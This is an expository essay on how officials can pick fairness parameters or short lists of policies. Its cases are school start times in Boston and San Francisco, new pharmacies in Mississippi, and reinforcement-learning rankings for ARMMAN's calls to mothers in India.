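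A harder problem is that laws, budgets and lobbying constrain what officials choose. Someone who applied the method to American regulations might find an alpha of 0 for income because the officials followed the standard calculation, whatever they believed. Officials may also have had different information from the analyst. A committee that rejects a drug for a deprived group because it distrusts the trial will look as if it cares little about inequality.

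Pardeshi and colleagues hope that a learned welfare function could help people understand an official's priorities, or imitate a successful official in new situations. They concede that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, but think that restricting the model to p-means reduces the risk. The restriction excludes some strange rules, but it doesn't protect against a record of bad decisions. If a health authority has neglected its poorest districts for decades, the method may fit its decisions very well with an alpha near zero, and a planner who used that value would continue the neglect.

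## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Officials can also compare finished policies and pick one without first choosing a parameter. Two American school districts chose their start times this way, with help from some of the same researchers. Boston published a new schedule in December 2017 and withdrew it about two weeks later. San Francisco's officials explored thousands of schedules before choosing one in 2021, and the district has kept those start times.

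School start times are hard to change because schools share buses. One bus can serve up to three schools each morning if they start about an hour apart, so a district that moves its high schools later usually has to move other schools earlier or pay for more buses. Doctors recommend later starts for teenagers, whose body clocks keep them awake at night, but more than 74% of Boston's high school students started before 8:00. The district was already spending over a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport.

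### How Boston set its weights

Dimitris Bertsimas, who had earlier worked on the price of fairness, built a scheduling model for Boston with two doctoral students at MIT. As Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain, the model gives each schedule t a cost $C_k(t)$ on every objective k, such as the number of buses or of teenagers who start too early. A computer then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum:

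$$\min_t \sum_k w_k\,C_k(t)$$

The district chose both the objectives and the weights $w_k$.

One possible objective was to give people the start times they preferred. In autumn 2016, the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time between 7:00 and 9:30, and decided to count a parent's rating twice as much as a staff member's. Opinions were divided, as they were in the surveys about health, with supporters and critics of every start time at every school. Raising the average score by one point could take dozens of extra buses, and the district gave up on the score.

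A wider consultation produced four goals: start more high school students after 8:00, send more elementary students home before 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education students, and move money from buses to classrooms. The district wanted to pursue all four equitably. People can agree on these goals and still disagree about how much weight each should get, so officials compared scenarios. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a scenario labelled "Optimal", although it was optimal for only one set of weights.

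The model can include a penalty for inequity, equal to the squared difference between two groups' average inconvenience. The weight on this penalty is a fairness parameter, but unlike alpha, it can favour a schedule that helps nobody. Suppose two groups of equal size have inconvenience scores of 3 and 1. Raising the second group's score to 3 increases the overall average from 2 to 3 but reduces the squared difference from 4 to 0. If the average has a weight of 1, the model selects this worse schedule whenever the weight on equity exceeds 0.25, which violates the monotonicity axiom.

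Boston's plan didn't have this fault, at least for racial groups. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports the district's own analysis in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Families preferred starts between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old schedule, white students were the only group for whom this was the most common slot, and 39% of them had it. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have had it.

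The plan also did well on the district's other goals. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that up to $18 million could go to classrooms, while Goodman puts the lost savings at up to $15 million.

According to Bertsimas and colleagues, Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost to the district. WBUR (2017), a local radio station, reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times, and the Boston Teachers Union said that nearly half of all elementary students would move to start times of 7:30 or earlier. The model could penalise changes from the existing schedule, and the researchers had explored this option with the district. However, limiting change was not one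 of the four goals.

### Why Boston withdrew the plan

The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the new policy unanimously. Once families saw their own schools' times, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and protesters packed a committee meeting. On 22 December, superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan. In a letter quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), he wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

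Much of the opposition was about disruption. Some schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Families with children of different ages faced up to three bus schedules, and earlier dismissals meant paying for more after-school care. One father told WHDH (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*) that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to return to work.

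Others objected to how the district had decided. Its consultation had reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but Goodman found that the district had not properly explained how the times would shift or let families try out the model. A father quoted in WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) called the plan a "fait accompli". The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to recalculate any individual school's start time.

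Some people also objected to the trade-off itself. Parents complained that younger children would lose sleep and that teenagers would finish too late for jobs and activities. Most of the critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier areas, which suggests that some were defending good start times. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to adjust. The district had judged fairness by the start times each group would end up with, while these organisations were concerned with how hard the change would be for each group. Chang and the NAACP could therefore both be right, since changing the old times could cause harm even if they favoured white students.

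Joichi Ito, an MIT professor whom Goodman quotes, thought that people would have agreed the plan was better overall if they had understood its aims. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) lends this some support, since few parents had realised that later high schools meant earlier elementary schools. But a better explanation of the algorithm would not have helped parents who couldn't afford after-school care.

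Goodman suggests giving more weight to stability might have won more support but reduced equity. The objection to disruption was therefore partly an objection to this trade-off between stability and equity, and the district would still have had to decide how much equity to give up. Bertsimas and colleagues described the withdrawal as a delay to allow time to adjust the weights, but by 2019 the district had shelved the new times. It kept the team's bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year.

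### Thousands of schedules in San Francisco

In 2019, California passed a law requiring that, by July 2022, middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) had 133 schools and 18 or 19 different start times. In December 2020, while classes were online, its chief of operations asked Arthur Delarue, one of the doctoral students from the Boston project, for help.

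Delarue told UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules*, an article by the business school where he now teaches, that the team wanted schedules that were "good enough" rather than the best. Lian, in a talk also titled *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, divided the method into three parts:

1. A fast algorithm finds a good schedule for given objectives. It uses a rough estimate of bus costs, so each run took tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.
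2. The researchers use it to generate a large and varied set of schedules that are all close to the best. In San Francisco there were a few thousand.
3. Officials search the set themselves. They had a Google spreadsheet in which they ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted and got the best schedules that met them.

According to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and existing routines. An American committee on lung transplants used a dashboard in a similar way.

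Constraints can also lead officials to schedules that no set of weights would select. Take three invented schedules:

| Schedule | Bus costs | Students who move by an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| P | $20 million | 10,000 |
| R | $26 million | 5,000 |
| Q | $30 million | 0 |

To use a weighted sum, the official must put a dollar value on sparing one student such a move. P is best if that value is below $1,000, and Q is best if it is above. R is never best, although neither of the others dominates it. But an official who chooses the cheapest schedule that moves no more than 5,000 students gets R. That choice makes sense if sparing the first 5,000 students is worth at least $1,200 each and sparing the rest is worth at most $800 each, but a single fixed weight can't represent both values.

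The official may also change the limit after seeing what the district would have to give up to meet it. Interactive optimisation is meant to let people revise their priorities in response to actual solutions. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025) start from the problem that officials know what their district needs but can't compute schedules, so they depend on researchers who lack that knowledge. If every change requires another meeting and another run, officials will test few of their ideas.

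They conclude from a mathematical model of this exchange that making the two teams less dependent on each other matters more than making either team faster, so a district should invest in interactive tools before faster algorithms. That advice seems a little oversimplified, since officials could only use the San Francisco tool in this way because its algorithm was so fast.

The researchers say that the district's objectives were not well defined at first, and that using the tools on their own helped officials identify them. The adopted schedule aligned the afternoon finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together, a goal that was not among Boston's four. It is unclear from the schedule whether officials discovered this goal while exploring or had it in mind from the start.

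*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) later tested part of the idea in a simplified San Francisco with ten schools and three possible start times. Language models played parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden scoring rule, and discussed schedules with a second language model that could run the optimisation. The pair found the simulated person's best schedule 65% of the time after a full conversation, compared with 17% after a single exchange. This is good evidence that one statement of preferences is often not enough to identify the best schedule. But the scoring rules stayed fixed, so the experiment measured how well a system uncovers existing priorities and did not test whether seeing schedules changes them.

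### What San Francisco adopted

From August 2021, every school was to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. SFUSD (2021) announced that 48 schools would keep their existing times, 27 would move by half an hour or less, 37 by 40 to 50 minutes, and 15 by an hour or more. It expected to save about $3 million a year on buses. The researchers later estimated the saving at nearly $5.5 million.

San Francisco's new schedule also drew complaints. *How Lowellites are managing time with the new bell schedule*, from the high school student newspaper The Lowell, describes students struggling to fit in jobs and activities after the later finish. But the district kept the times for a second year and moved three remaining schools to 9:30 (SFUSD, 2022), and its website still lists the same three start times.

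INFORMS reports that in a 2022 survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student analysis of 6,304 responses, found more modest satisfaction, averaging 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Pacific Islander families averaged 3.68 and African American families 2.98. Given the number of responses, the figure of nearly 28,000 may count everyone the district invited to take the survey.

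Satisfaction depended heavily on which start time people got. Parents averaged 4.09 if their school had their first choice, 2.73 if it had their second and 1.84 if it had their third. If these averages cover the same respondents as the overall figure, between 39% and 63% of those respondents got their first choice. The survey shows that many families liked their new times, but it provides little evidence on whether the way officials chose those times made any difference.

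### How far the comparison holds

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new time | 105 of 125 (84%) | 79 of 127 in the announcement (62%) |
| Large changes | Some of two hours or more | An hour or more at 15 schools |
| Notice | About nine months | Less than three months |
| Legal deadline for later starts | None | July 2022 |
| Normal routine before the change | In force | Suspended for over a year |

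Any of these differences except the shorter notice could explain why San Francisco's schedule met less resistance. The state law prevented the district from keeping its old high school times, an option Boston had. The pandemic had already disrupted families' routines, and Delarue called it an opportunity "to start with a clean slate". Comparing two cities isn't enough to determine how much the spreadsheet also contributed.

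The cities also differed less in who saw the options than the usual account implies. Drossman and colleagues attribute Boston's failure to stakeholders feeling excluded, and list parents and principals among those who used the tools in San Francisco. But UVA Darden and INFORMS describe the tools as meant for policymakers and district leaders. Boston's officials had also compared scenarios, and both districts announced a single finished schedule to the public. If San Francisco's officials chose better, it was more likely because they could quickly test their own constraints, including limits on disruption.

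The smaller changes in San Francisco may therefore be a result of the method rather than a separate advantage. An official who can see how many schools would change their start times, and what would be lost by changing fewer, can reject a plan like Boston's before parents hear of it. But Boston could have added a penalty for large changes to its original model and compared the results, even though each run took 30 minutes.

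## New pharmacies in Mississippi: a short list that covers every parameter value

San Francisco's officials had a few thousand schedules to search. A list of four or five policies would be easier to discuss in a meeting, but whoever shortens the list decides which options the officials see. A portfolio is a short list guaranteed to include, for every value of the fairness parameter, at least one policy that scores close to the best available.

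The number c expresses how close. For benefits, it is the share of the best possible score that the list secures at every parameter value. For the earlier policies A = (16, 1), B = (9, 4) and C = (5, 5), the guarantees are:

| List | Guarantee c | Where the list does worst |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | egalitarian limit |
| C | 59% | p = 1 |
| B | 76% | p = 1 |
| A and B | 80% | egalitarian limit |
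| A and C | 82% | p ≈ 0.24 |
| A, B and C | 100% | |

B is the best single policy but isn't in the best pair, so adding a second policy to the best single one doesn't always give the best list of two.

For costs, c is the largest ratio, across all parameter values, of the lowest score on the list to the lowest possible score, so a perfect list has c = 1. In the power-cut example, a list with only Plan B has c = 1.13, because its total outage is 52 hours when 46 is possible, and this gap shrinks and then reverses as q rises.

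### Ten new pharmacies

Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, built portfolios for opening pharmacies in Mississippi. Many small American drugstores have closed as their costs rose, while the large chains can negotiate lower drug prices. They classify a census block group, which has 500 to 3,000 people, as a "medical desert" if more than 20% of its residents are below the poverty line and the nearest CVS, Walgreens or Walmart pharmacy is more than 2 miles away in urban areas or 10 miles in rural ones. By this definition, 348 of the state's 2,445 block groups are deserts. Block groups with a Black majority make up 35% of the total but 61% of the deserts. The definition ignores independent drugstores, so some of these deserts may have a pharmacy.

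The task is to add ten pharmacies to the 206 that the three chains already run. New pharmacies may lose money, but their combined losses can't exceed 2% of the revenue from all customers. The financial figures are placeholders. Every pharmacy costs $2,500 to run, and each resident brings in 10 cents, or 5 cents if they are below the poverty line. To break even, a pharmacy needs 25,000 customers above the line or 50,000 below it.

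Gupta and colleagues divide the population into 16 groups by congressional district, urban or rural location, and whether more than 20% of residents in their block group are poor. For each group, they calculate the average straight-line distance to a pharmacy, counting urban distances five times as much as rural ones because fewer urban residents have cars. The L_q norm then combines the 16 weighted distances into one score.

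The target was c = 1.15, which means for every q, some layout on the list is within 15% of the best. The paper's introduction mentions three solutions, but its results list four, for q = 1, 5.4, 13.5 and infinity. These would reduce the number of pharmacy deserts from 348 to 297, 301, 305 and 302, respectively. Between 70% and 80% of the block groups that would stop being deserts have a Black majority.

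The layouts have very different effects on some of the groups. These are the reductions in average distance for seven of them, where "poor" describes the block group and not each resident:

| Group | q = 1 | q = 5.4 | q = 13.5 | q → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rural, district 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Poor rural, district 2 | 12% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Poor rural, district 3 | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
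| Poor rural, district 4 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.63% |
| Poor urban, district 2 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Poor urban, district 4 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other urban, district 3 | 10% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 11% |

Residents of poor rural areas in district 3 have no reason to argue about q. The main conflict is between districts 2 and 4, since a higher q helps poor rural areas in district 2 but eliminates nearly all the gains for those in district 4.

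The layout for q = 1 puts the least emphasis on equality between groups, but it shortens the average distance for 12 of the 16 groups, while the egalitarian layout does so for only eight. The q = 1 layout also removes the most deserts, and much of its lead comes from urban areas, where it removes ten and the other three layouts remove one, none and four. Minimising the largest group distance does little for a group well below the maximum, even if many of its neighbourhoods are just over the two-mile limit.

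At q = 1, the score adds up 16 group averages, counting a small group as much as a large one and each urban mile five times, so it isn't utilitarian towards individual people. The layout for q = 5.4 has the shortest average distance for the population, so an official who picks q = 1 to minimise travel across the whole state would pick the wrong layout.

### Why a few policies are enough

A portfolio doesn't need a separate policy for each of the infinitely many values of q. *Which 𝐿𝑝 norm is the fairest?* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) had already replaced the whole range of norms in a facility-siting problem with a set whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The 2025 paper proves more generally that, for N groups and a guarantee of 1 + ε, a list of order log(N)/ε policies is enough.

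In the proof, $\|x\|_q$ is the L_q norm of the costs under policy x, and V(q) is the lowest L_q norm that any policy achieves.

1. For a fixed policy, the norm falls or stays the same as q rises. V(q) therefore never rises either.
2. V(1) is at most N times V(∞). The policy with the smallest maximum cost has a total of at most N times that maximum, and V(1) can't be higher than this total.
3. Put the best policy for q = 1 on the list. Raise q until V(q) has fallen by a factor of 1 + ε, add the best policy for that q, and continue in the same way up to infinity.
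4. For any q between two stops, use the policy x from the lower stop, $q_0$. It satisfies

$$\|x\|_q \;\le\; \|x\|_{q_0} \;=\; V(q_0) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,V(q)$$

V falls by a factor of 1 + ε between stops and by at most a factor of N overall, so the number of stops is at most about log(N)/log(1 + ε), which is close to log(N)/ε for small ε.

The argument works for any family of scores that starts at the total cost, ends at the largest single cost, and never rises in between. It does not use the formula for the L_q norm.

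For 16 groups and a margin of 15%, the bound is 21 policies. With 1,000 groups it would be about 50, so an analyst can divide the population more finely without making the list unmanageable. Tightening the margin lengthens the list much more, and getting within 1% of the best for 16 groups could take up to 280 policies.

The list for Mississippi needed only four layouts. The bound is higher than necessary because the norm of a single layout also falls as q rises, so the procedure may stop several times at the same layout without adding to the list.

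Gupta and colleagues also prove that some problems do need a list that grows with the logarithm of N, whatever fixed value of c the official accepts. A simplified version of their construction has three policies. Each imposes a large cost on one group and a small cost on each of a million others:

| Policy | Cost to one group | Cost to each of the others | Norm at q = 1 | Norm at q = 1.5 | Norm at q = 3 |
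|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.1 | 100,010 | 1,001 | 12.6 |
| Second | 100 | 0.01 | 10,100 | 159 | 100 |
| Third | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

Each of the three policies has the lowest, and so best, score at one of these values of q, where the other two score at least five times as high. A list that omits any of them therefore misses the best score by a factor of at least five at that value. Adding a fourth such policy takes a hundred times as many groups, so the list grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

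The proof assumes that someone can find the best policy for a given q. If a computer can only get within a factor of β of the best, the guarantee weakens to β(1 + ε). Finding the best policy is hard with subsidised pharmacies. Even checking whether a given set of pharmacies can stay within the permitted losses can be as hard as splitting a list of numbers into two halves with equal sums, for which no fast general method is known. Gupta and colleagues designed a fast algorithm, but its solutions may have slightly more than twice the permitted losses. At a 2% subsidy, it is only proven to get within a factor of 1,000 of the best result for distances, which is too loose to help a planner. They solved the Mississippi problem exactly instead, so the 15% margin holds there, but exact solutions may not be practical for much larger problems.

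### Why not the whole frontier, or one policy?

The Pareto frontier also avoids the need to choose a parameter, but it can be far longer than a portfolio. Suppose two groups have to share a cost of 1 and can divide it in any proportion. Every division is Pareto efficient, so the frontier is infinite. But the equal division alone is a perfect portfolio for the L_q norms, because it ties with every other division at q = 1 and is the best at any higher q.

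One policy is rarely enough, though. Computer scientists studied whether one could be enough long before portfolios, under the name simultaneous approximation. Kumar and Kleinberg (2006), in *Fairness Measures for Resource Allocation*, stressed that an allocation that approximates all the others at once may not exist. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, give an example with three places and two facilities, and credit Kumar and Kleinberg with earlier such examples.

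With numbers filled in, it might look like this. Two towns of 5,000 people lie a mile apart, and one person lives 100 miles from both. A planner can open two pharmacies:

| Layout | Total distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| One in each town | 100 miles | 100 miles |
| One in a town, one next to the remote resident | 5,000 miles | 1 mile |

Opening one pharmacy in each town makes the longest distance 100 times the minimum possible, while the other layout makes the total distance 50 times its minimum. In general, with n people in this arrangement, any single layout is off by a factor of order √n at one end of the range of q. A list with both layouts contains the best one for every q, and the best layout changes at about q = 1.85.

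In *Balancing Notions of Equity*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023) describe the same conflict in dividing up work. Suppose there are 100 identical tasks, one worker who needs an hour for each, and 99 who need ten hours. Giving every task to the fast worker minimises total hours, while spreading the tasks out minimises the longest shift. Any single schedule has a value at least 5.3 times the best possible on one of these measures.

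A single policy does better when the outcomes are benefits. Goel and Meyerson prove that it is enough to check the lowest outcome, the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the total. If a policy achieves at least a share c of the highest possible value of each sum, it also achieves at least that share of the highest possible score under every welfare function that treats people alike, never falls when someone gains, has diminishing returns, and equals zero when everyone has nothing. These functions include every p-mean with p at most 1. Policy B's lowest outcome is 4 out of a possible 5 (80%) and its total is 13 out of a possible 17 (76%), so its 76% guarantee covers all of these functions, including many that are not p-means.

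In Example 2, where a resource produces four times as much for the first group as for the second, the equal division gives outcomes of 2 and 0.5. Its total is 62.5% of the highest possible total, 4, and its lowest outcome is 62.5% of the highest possible lowest outcome, 0.8. An official who does not know their own alpha can therefore get at least 62.5% of the best score by dividing the resource equally. No other division has a better guarantee, because giving either group more lowers one of these two percentages.

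Goel and Meyerson show that when the possible allocations form a convex set, some single allocation has a fairly good guarantee. The guarantee weakens only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest possible average and the highest possible minimum, which is 2.5 in Example 2. They construct this allocation by averaging a few good ones, which works for benefits because the average of two allocations keeps at least half of what each achieves. With costs, the average keeps half of the worse policy's costs, which may be many times the lowest possible. Even allowing fractions of a pharmacy wouldn't solve the problem in the example with the two towns.

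Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2008), in *Fair welfare maximization*, later proposed a "fairness ratio" for judging an allocation without choosing a welfare function. *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026) uses a related comparison of sums for resources that a planner must allocate before knowing what comes next. Both approaches avoid choosing a parameter, but a single allocation that is acceptable under every welfare function may not be very good under any of them.

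Goel and Meyerson suggest opening every facility that appears in any of several good layouts. In Mississippi, this would mean building all four layouts, with up to 40 new pharmacies instead of ten. Nobody would have to choose a layout, but a state that could afford 40 pharmacies would presumably want the best locations for 40 rather than a combination of layouts designed for ten.

### The family still has to be chosen

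A portfolio covers every parameter value within one family of functions, and it may fail for another family even if both run from the total cost to the largest single cost. One alternative to the L_q norms adds up only the k highest costs. At k = 1 it gives the largest cost, and when k equals the number of groups it gives the total. Take three policies for 100 groups:

| Policy | Sum of the k highest costs | Norm at q = 2 |
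|---|---|---|
| One group bears 10, the rest nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Ten groups bear 1.1 each, the rest nothing | 1.1k, up to 11 | 3.5 |
| All 100 groups bear 1 each | k | 10 |

For sums of the k highest costs, the first and last policies form a perfect portfolio. The last is best when k is below 10, the first is best when k is above 10, and they tie at 10. But under the L_q norm with q = 2, both score almost three times as high as the omitted policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that this gap can grow without limit. In some problems, two policies are perfect for the sums of the highest costs, but the number needed for the L_q norms grows with the number of groups.

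Goel and Meyerson proved that, for costs, a single policy that does well on every sum of the k highest costs also does well on every L_q norm. The result doesn't extend to lists, because a different policy in the list may do well at each k, and there may be some intermediate q at which none of them does well.

An analyst could cover a wider family of rules to be safe, but the list may become too long to be useful. *Balancing Notions of Equity* considers rules that weight costs by rank, much as Gini functions do for benefits. For some problems, the list for these rules must grow almost as fast as a power of the number of groups, even if the official accepts a weak guarantee.

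Weighted sums can require an even longer list. Boston's planners weighted their objectives this way, and an official might want to weight groups too, for instance to prioritize a neglected district regardless of its current distances. Suppose three policies impose costs of (3, 36), (36, 3) and (9, 9) on two groups. The first policy is best if only the first group counts, the second if only the second group counts, and the third if both count equally. In each case, the other two policies have more than twice the weighted cost, so a list with c = 2 must include all three. Gupta and colleagues extend this example to N groups and show that such a list may need $2^N - 1$ policies, which would be 65,535 for Mississippi's 16 groups.

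The guarantee for the four pharmacy layouts therefore applies only to officials who disagree about q but agree on everything else in the score. It doesn't cover someone who thinks urban miles should count twice as much as rural ones instead of five times, or who would divide the population by race instead of by district. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that officials must specify their objectives, and that it is unclear how sensitive the layouts are to the choice of groups. The choice of groups seems the more serious gap for Mississippi, since people who have never heard of an L_q norm may still have firm views on which groups should count.

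### What a close score can hide

A guarantee applies to the combined score, so it doesn't limit how much any one group may lose. A and B tie at p = 0.5, so even a list that guarantees the full score there could include A and leave out B, which gives the second group four times as much as A does.

At high values of q, the norm can also be similar for two situations with very different distances. Suppose one group travels 20 miles to a pharmacy and another travels 10. If the 10-mile trip becomes 22 miles, the total distance rises by 40%, but the norm at q = 13.5 rises by only 12%. A list with a margin of 15% could therefore include the longer trips and leave out the shorter ones.

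The four layouts differ only slightly in the total number of deserts they remove in Mississippi, from 43 to 51. But of the 37 deserts in district 4, the layout for q = 1 removes 11, the layout for q = 5.4 removes five, and the other two remove none. An official who looked only at the scores or the statewide totals might think the choice hardly mattered.

Gupta and colleagues recommend that policymakers compare the layouts on several measures, and they hope the options will help people in different districts campaign for pharmacies near them. Such campaigns would at least make the disagreement public. Residents of district 4 would have good reason to support the layout for q = 1, while those in the rural parts of district 2 would have reason to oppose it. But none of the four layouts removes any of the 47 deserts in district 1. To help residents there, a planner would have to add a requirement,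 such as at least one new pharmacy in each district, and compute a new portfolio.

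## Health calls to mothers in India: short lists of learned policies

Each pharmacy layout was a fixed set of sites, but many services have to decide every week whom to help next, so their policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds such a rule by trying out actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually shifting towards those that bring more reward over time. When a policy affects several groups, each group has its own reward, and the welfare function scores the groups' totals.

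ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers call mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a small fraction each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, a system that began ranking mothers for these calls in April 2022 and has benefited more than 350,000 of them.

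SAHELI counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It uses details such as her age, education and income to predict how likely she is to start or stop listening, with and without a call. It then calculates her Whittle index, which is the hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. The index is high for mothers whose listening depends on the call and low for those who would listen anyway. Each week, the health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

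In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calls ranked this way prevented 32% of the decline in listening that occurred without calls. Calling mothers in turn prevented 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Sharing the calls evenly would therefore greatly reduce listening. But SAHELI's standard reward is one point per engaged mother per week, so it maximizes the total number of points regardless of which mothers listen. If a call has less effect on women who share a phone, they will get fewer calls.

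In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues used ARMMAN's data to study which calling policies would be best at other values of p. They built portfolios that contain, for every p up to 1, a policy that achieves at least a share c of the best possible score at that p.

### Averaging before or after scoring

A learned policy rarely produces the same result twice, because chance affects who picks up the phone and who keeps listening. An analyst can score each run and then average the scores, or average each group's outcomes over the runs and then score the averages:

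$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_p(u)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_p\big(\mathbb{E}[u]\big)$$

In an invented example, two groups of mothers compete for calls over 12 weeks. Under Policy L, a coin toss decides which group gets all the calls. Mothers in that group listen for 9 weeks on average, while the others listen for 1. Policy M splits the calls between the groups, and both listen for 4 weeks.

| Score | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p → −∞ |
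|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, scoring each run first | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| L, averaging outcomes first | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M, either way | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An analyst who scores each run prefers L when p is above 0.5 and M when it is below. An analyst who averages the outcomes before scoring them finds that two groups get 5 weeks each, and prefers L at every p. So a committee can agree on p and still disagree about the policy.

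*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) scores each run before averaging, because otherwise a policy like L counts as fair even though every run is unfair. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) adds that a policy can score best on average outcomes and still score zero in every run. Under Nash welfare, this happens if each run leaves one group with nothing.

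Finding the best policy is harder, however, when each run is scored separately. Fan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest Nash welfare in this case, although an efficient method exists for the Nash welfare of average outcomes. A policy that is fair within each run also has to depend on what each group has already received. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a robot taxi has time for either three rides in neighbourhood A or one ride in A and one in B. To serve both neighbourhoods, it has to leave A after the first ride, so its location alone doesn't determine what it should do next.

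Kim and colleagues designed their method for both orders. They recommend scoring each run first when a single run matters most, and averaging outcomes first when the policy runs many times and the rewards add up. They average outcomes first for the health calls, which seems reasonable because chance probably largely evens out within large groups of mothers. They do the same for disaster relief, where it is harder to defend because a neighbourhood that loses out after one disaster can't count on making up the loss after a later one.

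### Working upwards from the egalitarian end

The main algorithm, p-MeanPortfolio, starts at a very low p and increases it to 1. Let V(p) be the highest score that any available policy achieves at p. As p increases, neither V(p) nor the score of any fixed policy decreases.

The starting value for N groups is

$$p_0 = -\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/c)}$$

For 12 groups and c = 0.9, this is about −23.6. Everything below $p_0$ is covered because the lowest outcome almost determines the score there. For negative p, leaving every other group out of the sum in the p-mean shows that the score is at most $N^{1/|p|}$ times the lowest outcome, and at $p_0$ this factor is exactly 1/c. If $\pi_0$ is the best policy at $p_0$, then for any lower p

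$$M_p(\pi_0)\;\ge\;\min(\pi_0)\;\ge\;c\,M_{p_0}(\pi_0)\;=\;c\,V(p_0)\;\ge\;c\,V(p)$$

The value −23.6 corresponds to an alpha of 24.6. With 12 groups, the first policy would therefore be good enough even for someone with an alpha of 28.9, the median from the English face-to-face interviews.

A line search then finds how far up the current policy remains good enough:

1. Set a to the current p and b to 1.
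2. If the current policy's score at a is at least c times V(b), stop. The policy is good enough everywhere between a and b, because its own score is no lower further up and the best score is no higher further down.
3. Otherwise, find V at the midpoint. If the policy's score at a is at least √c times that value, move a up to the midpoint. If it isn't, move b down to the midpoint. Return to step 2.

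If the search stops at b = 1, the list is complete. If it stops earlier, the algorithm adds the best policy at b to the list and starts a new search from b. The test in step 3 uses √c, which is stricter than c, so the guarantee still holds and the search ends sooner.

With the policies A = (16, 1), B = (9, 4) and C = (5, 5) and c = 0.8, the algorithm starts at p = −3.11, where C is best. The first line search stops at about −0.03, where B is best, and the second at about 0.74, where A is best. A is good enough from there up to p = 1. The algorithm finds the best policy at six values of p and lists all three policies. The list meets the guarantee but isn't always the shortest possible, since here A and C alone would have secured 82% of the best value at every p.

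Kim and colleagues bound its length by the ratio κ between the largest and smallest possible rewards. Each search except perhaps the last raises V by a factor of at least 1/√c, and V can rise by at most a factor of κ overall. The number of searches is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/c)}+1$$

or 88 for κ = 100 and c = 0.9. The bound for the pharmacies depended on the number of groups instead. That doesn't work for benefits, because even with two groups, the highest possible average can be any multiple of the highest possible minimum.

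The proof requires every reward to be positive, which isn't true in two of the three test cases. Under the standard reward, a mother who doesn't listen counts as zero, and a taxi that makes an illegal move loses 10 points. The argument can be fixed if every group's total stays positive, but the bound then depends on the difference in V between the two ends of the range, which nobody knows in advance.

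### How fast the score can change

A policy that is best at p should also do well at a slightly higher value q. Kim and colleagues prove that it falls short of the best score at q by at most

$$(q-p)\,U H\,\kappa\ln\kappa$$

where H is the number of steps in a run and U is the largest reward per step. This guarantees that each line search ends after a limited number of steps. It also gives a reason to start training for one p from the policy already found for a nearby p, which can save computing time.

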